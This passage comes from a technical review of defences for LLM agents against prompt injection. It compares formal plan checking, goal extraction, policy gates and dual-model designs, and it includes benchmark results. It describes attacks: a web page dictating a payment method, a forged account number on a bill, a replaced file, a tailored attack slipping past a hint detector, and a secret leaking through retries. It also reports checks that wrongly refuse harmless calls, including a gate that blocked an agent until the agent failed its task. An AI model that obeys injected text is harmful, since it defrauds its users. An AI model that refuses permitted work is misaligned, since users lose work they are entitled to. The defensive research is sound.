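One path skips the payment, so the check fails and CaMeLoT sends the planner a counterexample. The easiest repair is to delete the first line. The new plan passes, and the agent pays the bill twice. The formula is also too weak, since it accepts a payment to the stranger.

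Rules that models write for agents can be too permissive or too strict. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a model-written rule against misplacing a lit candle did not check whether the agent was picking one up, while other rules were too rigid because the requirements were vague. In *Environment Steering* (2026), a model generated rules for each task. The researchers checked rules by hand but accept that some may still be too strict and others too permissive.

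### Typed obligations in CaMeLoT

CaMeLoT can extract a goal from the user's request before it checks the plan. The extracting model doesn't write temporal logic. It fills in one of ten fixed forms, which Nikolaou and colleagues call typed obligations. For the bill, it might propose:

- every path calls `pay`;
- every call to `pay` leads to a call to `send_message`;
- the plan calls no other tool that changes anything.

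Ordinary trusted code then rejects any obligation that is malformed or names an unknown tool, and compiles the rest into formulas. NL2LTL, a tool in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, similarly sorts instructions into ready-made patterns.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested whether the forms are necessary by having four models write formulas directly for AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. A task counts as clean if every formula for it has valid syntax and uses only names that exist.

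| Method | Clean tasks | Valid formulas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, direct | 12 | 182 of 655 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 79 | 574 of 612 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, direct | 96 | 493 of 494 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | 94 | 551 of 554 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, typed obligations | 97 | 182 of 182 |

The forms help weak models a great deal. GPT-4.1 nano, for example, used invented names in 419 formulas. With Haiku 4.5, the forms save only one task. Even a valid formula can express the wrong goal.

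A second test compared the extracted goals with the known correct solution of each task. Haiku 4.5 recovered exactly the required set of tools in 85 of the 97 tasks (87.6%), or 88 (90.7%) if "faithful" goals, which make an action conditional where the request does, are also counted. Banking was the weakest suite, with the wrong set extracted in 4 of its 16 tasks, even though every obligation had passed the check on names.

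These scores cover only part of what the user wants. The labels list the tools that change something, but not their arguments or results. For the electricity bill, the label would be `pay` and `send_message`. A goal that requires both calls would count as exact even if it let the agent pay the stranger, message the landlord, or send the message before the payment, or if it ignored whether the bank accepted the transfer. The typed obligations can express the order of calls and some conditions on arguments, such as a trusted payee, but this test doesn't measure whether the model gets them right.

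A third test covers some of these conditions on a small scale. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote 20 cases, 12 based on AgentDojo and 8 on their security operations centre, each with one correct plan and one faulty plan. The extracted formulas accepted every correct plan, rejected every faulty one, and were equivalent to formulas written by hand. But the researchers designed the cases around the ten forms, so a suitable form always existed. Even in a random sample, 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

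### Checking the rules by hand or against examples

Soteria relies more on people. A language model drafts the tool contracts and policy rules, then He and colleagues go through the policy clause by clause to check that every rule about changing data has at least one formula, if a monitor could enforce that rule from the record of tool calls. This took a few hours for each benchmark, and their later audit still found errors.

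An airline can spend a few hours on its rules because they apply to every customer, but nobody will spend that long on one request to pay a bill. The rules also formalize what the airline wants. Soteria has no comparable review of whether a plan's goal matches the customer's request.

MENTOR automates more of the review. One model translates the manual into formulas, and a second writes example traces and labels each as compliant or not. Ordinary code reports where the formulas and labels disagree. The translator then revises the formulas or contests the label, and a third model settles remaining disputes. The process stops when the formulas agree with the labels or after a fixed number of rounds. Anand and colleagues describe agreement as some evidence, but not proof, that the formulas match the manual. If both models misread an ambiguous rule in the same way, the examples won't reveal the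 error.

Before the first tool call, the labeler turns the user's request into a structured record, such as a travel request from Toronto to Chicago in business class with no urgent reason. This record only activates a duty that the specification already contains. A similar record for bills could have fields for the company and the person to notify. If it had no field for "unless it's already paid", that condition would be lost.

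Research on access control provides some evidence that conditions are easily lost in translation. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested policies that a model wrote directly. The policies omitted the ownership condition in 60% of the cases that required one, and the status condition in 44%. One typical error turned "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. An assistant making the same kind of error would turn "the electricity company" into any company that sends a bill.

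### Asking the user

Zhu and Wang give authority only to the approved contract, not to free text, and they leave the translation of the user's request into that contract out of scope. The value of their theorem to the user therefore depends on whether she understood the contract she approved.

A user study gives reason for doubt. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories, such as spending money. Their rate of blocking excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each action separately. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and participants approved 133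 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Participants were judging plain-language descriptions of single actions, and people would probably do no better with temporal formulas.

People may do better with concrete cases. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs from a request, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the rate at which they correctly judged model-written code rose from 40% to 84%.

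The same method could work for the bill. "Make a payment now" and "make sure the company has been paid" lead to different actions if a direct debit has already gone through. The assistant could ask, "If the bill is already paid, should I pay it again?" The user can answer that without knowing any logic. But the method finds an ambiguity only if the candidates differ on it. If every candidate assumes that the user means the newest bill, the assistant won't ask about older ones. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) describes prompts that give a model the stated goals and the plan, and ask what other goals the person might have had in mind. These prompts could widen the range of candidates.

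### Alignment defined by oracles

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, try to define agreement with the user's task directly. They use oracles, which are idealized functions that always give the right answer. The oracle $H_p$ extracts the objective $o_0$ from the user's prompt $p$. Two more oracles answer yes (1) or no (0):

$$o_0 = H_p(p), \qquad H_{Tr}(\mathit{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0) = 1, \qquad H_a(a_t, \mathit{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0) = 1$$

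*Task alignment* means that the agent is allowed to pursue the objective and that the run so far, $\mathit{Tr}_{t-1}$, serves it. *Action alignment* means that the next action $a_t$ serves it too. Siu and colleagues also require that instructions come from authorized sources and that data move only where permissions allow. An action is secure if all four properties hold.

Siu and colleagues give the example of an assistant ordering ingredients for dinner. A recipe website contains the text "use payment method ending in 9876", and the agent obeys. They call this a violation because the website had no authority to choose the payment method, even though the action serves the task. But their combined formula allows instructions from an unauthorized source whenever $H_a = 1$ (the action serves the task), and it already requires $H_a = 1$ for every action. The condition on sources therefore excludes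 nothing further, and the payment counts as secure if the data flow is permitted. Whether an agent may pay an account number from a stranger's email would likewise depend largely on how $H_a$ defines serving the task.

The framework does not prove that any agent is aligned with its user's task. Siu and colleagues compare the oracles to the ideal functions that cryptographers use to state what a protocol should achieve. Real systems would have to approximate the oracles with formal checks or a model acting as judge, and such judges may be inconsistent under attack. Siu and colleagues also say they cannot prove the four properties are sufficient for security, and they exclude attacks on availability.

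Even perfect oracles would not guarantee completion. If an agent finds the bill and then stops, every step it took served the objective. $H_p$ takes only the prompt as input, so two users who type the same sentence but mean different bills get the same objective.

### A void guarantee or a narrower one

Developers prove properties of agents so that users don't have to trust a language model. If a model writes the goal, one could argue that the guarantee is void. That model may also make the same mistakes as the planner. If the planner wrongly takes "the bill" to mean last month's, a goal extractor built on the same model may well do so too, and the proof will then succeed despite the error. In CaMeLoT's AgentDojo tests, Haiku 4.5 both wrote the plans and extracted the goals.

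The other position is that the proof assumes the formula expresses the request, just as it assumes the bank's tool works as documented. Goals written by people require the same assumption. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that subtle errors are not limited to policies written by models. *ToolGuardian* (2026) likewise treats its deterministic rules as an executable specification, not as proof that the policy is complete.

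CaMeLoT's extractor reads only the user's request and a fixed vocabulary, so a hostile email cannot change the goal. Even a wrong goal cannot authorize a forbidden payment, because CaMeL still checks every call.

The second position is right about the logic, because the theorem about the formula and the security guarantee both still hold. But how much the user can rely on the completion proof depends on how often a plan passes it and still does the wrong thing, which CaMeLoT's extraction tests do not measure.

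Researchers could measure it by adapting a method that Lahiri describes for specifications. It checks whether a specification accepts known correct results, and how many it rejects after someone has altered them to be wrong. For agents, the test could have four parts:

1. Extract a goal from each of AgentDojo's 97 requests, and have people write a second set of goals by hand.
2. Check both sets against several correct plans per task, including plans that handle an already paid bill. Rejections show that a goal is too strong.
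3. Check them against plans with realistic mistakes, such as a wrong payee. The plans that failed 22 of the tasks although CaMeL and CaMeLoT both allowed them would be a good start, because a model really wrote them. Acceptances show that a goal is too weak.
4. Repeat the extraction with a different model from the planner's, to see whether the two make the same mistakes.

People who make such requests should decide which outcomes count as correct, since AgentDojo's checks are also someone's formalization. If the extracted goals caught about as many faulty plans as the handwritten ones and rejected no more good plans, it would matter little that a model wrote them. If they mostly accepted plans containing the planner's own mistakes, the completion proof would add little assurance that the plan is right.

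## How much completion the secure designs lose in tests

The CaMeL paper reported in 2025 that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests of the same design have produced lower scores, some less than half the original 77%.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) each use CaMeL as a baseline for the design they propose. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it alongside CaMeLoT. The table gives CaMeL's completion rate in each test when there was no attack.

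| Test | Model | AgentDojo tasks | Policy checks | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | All 97 | Default settings | 30.9% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | All 97 | On | 50.5% |
| Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 16 banking tasks, 3 runs each | Off | 66.7% |
| Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Same | On | 37.5% |
| Garby and colleagues | MiMo-v2.5 | Same | Off | 70.8% |
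| Garby and colleagues | MiMo-v2.5 | Same | On | 37.5% |

Part of the spread comes from the model. According to Hu and colleagues, the CaMeL paper reports that CaMeL completes only about 35% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Hu and colleagues' own test, an undefended agent with that model solved 61.9% of the tasks, and CaMeL trailed it by 31 points instead of 7. CaMeL's planner has to write a correct program without seeing any results, and this may be harder for a weak model than reacting to one result at a time.

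The number of retries also affects completion. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop from 35% to 30.9% to cutting the planner's attempts from ten to three, which they did to reduce computation. But retries also weaken CaMeL's security, because the retry loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks where data came from. Garby and colleagues point out that a secret can determine whether the policy blocks an attempt. Each attempt can then leak one bit, and a program that keeps retrying can leak the whole secret.

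### The cost of the policy checks

Garby and colleagues developed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label for its source and secrecy. They proved, with a proof checked in the proof assistant Lean, that secret inputs cannot affect public outputs in any LLMbda program, including programs that a model writes during the run. The theorem ignores differences in whether a run finishes, so it does not cover task completion, which they measured on AgentDojo's banking suite.

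Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, ran with its checks on throughout and solved 75.0% of the banking tasks with both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.7-plus, and 64.6% with MiMo-v2.5. CaMeL did about as well with its checks off, but enabling them roughly halved its score. With only 16 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals extend about 19 to 27 points in each direction, so the small differences between Randori and unchecked CaMeL are weak evidence that either is better.

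Other tests make the drop in CaMeL's score more convincing. In the run by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL completed 6 of the 16 banking tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, again 37.5%. Three quite different models thus reached the same figure, which suggests that the policy limits completion on this suite and that a better planner would not raise it much. Garby and colleagues also cite a test on the Slack suite of TypeGuard, a similar system written in Haskell. TypeGuard went from completing 15 of 21 tasks to completing 8 when its developers enabled the policies, and CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

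Randori avoids much of this loss because its planner may endorse untrusted data itself, whereas PRUDENTIA leaves that to the user. The planner decides what to endorse while writing the program, before the agent reads anything untrusted. For the electricity bill, it could endorse whatever account number the email contains. The payment would then go through, but so would a payment to a stranger who had forged the bill. The only two successful attacks among Randori's 1,296 attacked runs were similar. The user had asked the agent to pay according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

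Without endorsement, Randori blocks that attack, but its completion falls from 75.0% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. Both figures are still well above CaMeL's 37.5%, perhaps because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. Randori's results therefore don't show that a system could enforce CaMeL's full policy without losing tasks.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL's policy checks also had few attacks to stop. In 97 of the 144 banking cases, the attack requires a step that the plan for the user's task would never contain, so fixing the plan in advance is usually enough. Attacks succeeded in 5 of the 622 attacked CaMeL runs that finished with the checks off, and in none of the 588 that finished with them on. Against these attacks, which are fixed texts, the checks seem to prevent too little to justify halving completion. But an attacker who could guess the plan would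 target the arguments of calls it already contains, which only the policy protects.

### Three causes of a lost task

A secure agent can fail a task because the planner wrote a wrong plan, because the policy refused a harmless call, or because nobody could choose the right steps before reading the data. Comparing CaMeL and CaMeLoT helps separate these causes. Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems on all 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. They switched off CaMeLoT's plan repair, except for one attempt to replace unsupported code.

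| Suite | Both complete | Both run a wrong plan | Both refuse | Only CaMeLoT completes | Only CaMeL completes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 22 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Slack | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Travel | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Banking | 5 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 42 | 22 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

In the full design, a plan has to get past both systems, so without repair it would complete about 42 of the 97 tasks.

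Wrong plans account for 22 lost tasks, including half of the tasks in the travel suite. Nikolaou and colleagues expect stronger planning models to reduce this number. A proof could also help if someone had specified the right goal for each task, but a planner that never finds a correct plan would still fail.

Refusals are the larger group. Both systems refused the same 17 tasks and differed on another 16, mostly because of checks that CaMeL can make only during the run. If exactly one system refused each of those 16, CaMeL refused 26 tasks in total and CaMeLoT 24. Some of the refused plans would have failed anyway, so not every refusal means one fewer completed task. CaMeL refused about 8 of the 16 banking tasks here, while in tests by Garby and colleagues, which used other models, it completed about 5 fewer banking tasks with the checks enabled.

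Better proof techniques could recover only a few of these tasks. CaMeLoT treats a value as untrusted whenever it can't prove in advance that the value is trusted. In the workspace suite, it only partly reproduces CaMeL's trust labels for 13 of the 14 tools that read data, which probably explains why six of the seven tasks that only CaMeL completes are in that suite. With a more detailed model of the tools, CaMeLoT might complete those seven. Better proofs wouldn't help with the 17 tasks that both systems refuse, because the plans for those tasks violate the policy. Completing them requires someone to relax the policy, mark a source as trusted, or ask the user.

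The table doesn't separate out tasks whose steps depend on data, but some of the refusals must be such tasks. Three banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on its contents, and Garby and colleagues found these impossible without endorsement. If the file contains the instructions, no planner can write the steps before the agent reads it, so there is no plan to prove anything about. If the planner can list the possible cases in advance, a proof can show that the plan has a branch for each, as Soteria's progress check does.

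### Computer use and bug fixing

AgentDojo probably understates this third cause, since Costa and colleagues counted only 20 of its 97 tasks as data dependent. Agents that operate a computer through its screen face the problem at almost every step. Foerster and colleagues tested their version of CaMeL on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop applications such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP. With frontier models, the secure design retained up to 57% of an ordinary agent's performance. With small open models, it outperformed the ordinary agent by up to 19%.

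Foerster and colleagues left the data-flow policies out of their OSWorld tests, so the loss there comes from the difficulty of planning without seeing the screen, plus any mistakes by the models that read it, rather than from refusals. The planner can't determine from a one-sentence request whether a browser is already open, for example. The researchers added standard routines for such situations, including cookie banners and failed clicks, to the planner's instructions. This lengthened the average plan from about 20 tool calls to 41. They say closing the gap this far took as much engineering as building an ordinary computer-use agent.

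The result is even more extreme on SWE-bench, where an agent has to repair a program using a bug report that anyone could have written. Hu and colleagues tested a strict dual-model agent in which the model that edits the code receives nothing from the model that reads the report. With GPT-5.2, it fixed none of 232 bugs. An undefended agent fixed 61.2%, but it carried out the attacker's instruction in 97.0% of the runs. CaMeL and FIDES let more information through than this agent, so they would not necessarily score zero.

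### Twin Agent's short hints

Hu and colleagues wanted to know how little information the acting model needs. In their design, called Twin Agent, an Explore Agent reads untrusted content but cannot act, and a Safe Agent acts but cannot read that content. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint about what to do next, of up to 200 characters on AgentDojo and 100 elsewhere. A language model screens each hint and blocks it if it looks like an injection.

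The table gives the share of tasks completed, followed by the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Benchmark | Model | Undefended | Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with injections (232 bugs) | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% / 97.0% | 62.5% / 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% / 41.5% | 62.9% / 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent (60 tasks) | GPT-5.2 | 95.0% / 10.0% | 95.0% / 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent (60 tasks) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% / 26.7% | 93.3% / 3.3% |

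Twin Agent hardly changes overall completion. On AgentDojo, it solved 14 of the 21 Slack tasks, compared with 19 for the undefended agent, but made up the difference in the other suites. On SWE-bench, it cost about twice as much to run.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that Twin Agent has no formal guarantee. Its security depends on the assumption that no short text can both get past the detector and make a strong model misbehave. They tested this assumption with a tailored attack on SWE-bench, which succeeded in 11 of 232 runs (4.7%). The attack failed every time when they repeated those 11 runs five times each, but an attacker needs only one success. Longer hints raised completion but also made the attack more effective. They didn't try a tailored attack on AgentDojo.

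A length limit also doesn't stop a short lie, such as a stranger's account number on the electricity bill, which fits easily into 200 characters. But on SWE-bench, a hundred characters per step were enough to take the agent from fixing no bugs to fixing as many as an undefended agent. The strict designs may therefore be failing many tasks because they block a very small amount of information, although nobody has shown how to let that much free text through and keep the security proof.

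### When checks raise completion

In some tests, agents completed more tasks with checks than without them. This happened with Soteria and MENTOR on customer service tasks, and much simpler checks can have the same effect. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four gates for the airline tasks in τ²-bench. Before a tool changes anything, a gate reads the database and tests the proposed call against one rule, such as whether a booking qualifies for cancellation. If the call breaks the rule, the gate blocks it and returns the reason to the agent.

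With GPT-4o mini, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% on 50 tasks with five runs each. A second test with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the lower end of the confidence interval for the gain is barely above zero, and Reddy and colleagues did not repeat this test.

The gain depends on how the benchmark works. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even one that the policy forbids, and the benchmark scores the final state of the database. A forbidden cancellation therefore makes the agent fail the task without producing an error message. If a gate blocks the cancellation, the agent can still finish correctly. Sometimes the block alone produces the right outcome. In one task, the user lies to obtain a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow, so the booking should stay as it is. Agents with the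 gates solved this task in all 16 runs, while agents without them solved it in at most one of 16. Blocking a call can't complete the electricity bill task, because that task requires a payment.

Gates added nothing where the tools already enforced the rules. On eight retail tasks, success went from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates. The difference is within the margin of error, and Reddy and colleagues attribute most of it to a mistake in one gate. The gates' accuracy also varied widely. The cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its blocks, but a gate for baggage rules was wrong in 40 of 42. In one airline task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never completed the task.

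*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* reports a similar pattern on τ²-bench, CAR-bench and MedAgentBench. When the rules appeared only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the setting. Checks in ordinary code removed a large class of these violations, and completion stayed the same or rose. The researchers attribute this to clear refusals, which lead the agent to try a permitted alternative instead of finishing with the wrong result. All three benchmarks test agents with a narrow job whose rules can be listed. But of the 80 security and safety benchmarks the researchers reviewed, 85% state no rules precise enough to verify.

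The survey by Dantas and colleagues is more pessimistic because of the experiment in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions rarely led to a completed task. That experiment used τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark on which the gates did well. Both results can be right, because the effect of a block depends on what the agent tries next. Some of the uncompleted tasks must also be ones that the agents would have failed without enforcement.

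Dantas and colleagues conclude that no approach is sound, complete, scalable and true to the meaning of the requirements while also preserving utility. They find that runtime monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. They rate the evidence for seven of their nine main claims at the lowest of the usual grades of certainty, which means that further studies would probably produce quite different figures.

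### A test that would measure the loss

An average completion rate doesn't show whether tasks fail because the agent is unreliable or because the policy makes them impossible. With GPT-4o mini and no gates, 29.6% of the airline runs succeeded, but only 8.0% of the tasks succeeded in all five runs, so many tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others. A task that the policy rules out fails every time. For example, if the user's electricity company is not on her list of trusted payees and nobody is available to approve the payment, the agent can't pay the bill, whatever its average completion rate.

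Researchers also count repeated runs in different ways. Foerster and colleagues use pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Reddy and colleagues report how often all $k$ attempts succeed. With five independent attempts, an agent that succeeds half the time on every task would score 97% on the first measure and 3% on the second. Pass@k is of little use for payments, because the user can't let the agent pay five times and keep the best result.

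None of the tests above isolates the price of the security guarantee, because they differ in the model, the tasks, the policies and the number of retries. A better comparison would use one strong model, all 97 AgentDojo tasks and the same retry limit for four setups:

1. an undefended agent that reads everything;
2. CaMeL with its policy checks off;
3. the same CaMeL plans with the checks on;
4. the same again, with a simulated user who approves correct payments and refuses wrong ones.

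The difference between the first two would show how much completion the agent loses by planning without seeing the data. The difference between the second and third would show how much it loses to the policy, and the fourth would show how much of that loss the user can recover by answering questions. Because a CaMeL plan is a program, researchers could run the same plan in the simulated environment once with the checks and once without, reusing the quarantined model's answers so that any difference comes from the checks alone.

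Even so, 97 tasks would give only a rough answer. If one task in ten changed its result when the checks were switched on, the 95% margin of error on a seven-point loss would be about six points, so a loss as small as the one in the CaMeL paper would barely be distinguishable from zero. The researchers would need more tasks, including many in which the next step depends on what the agent has just read, because the secure designs lose the most completion on those tasks.
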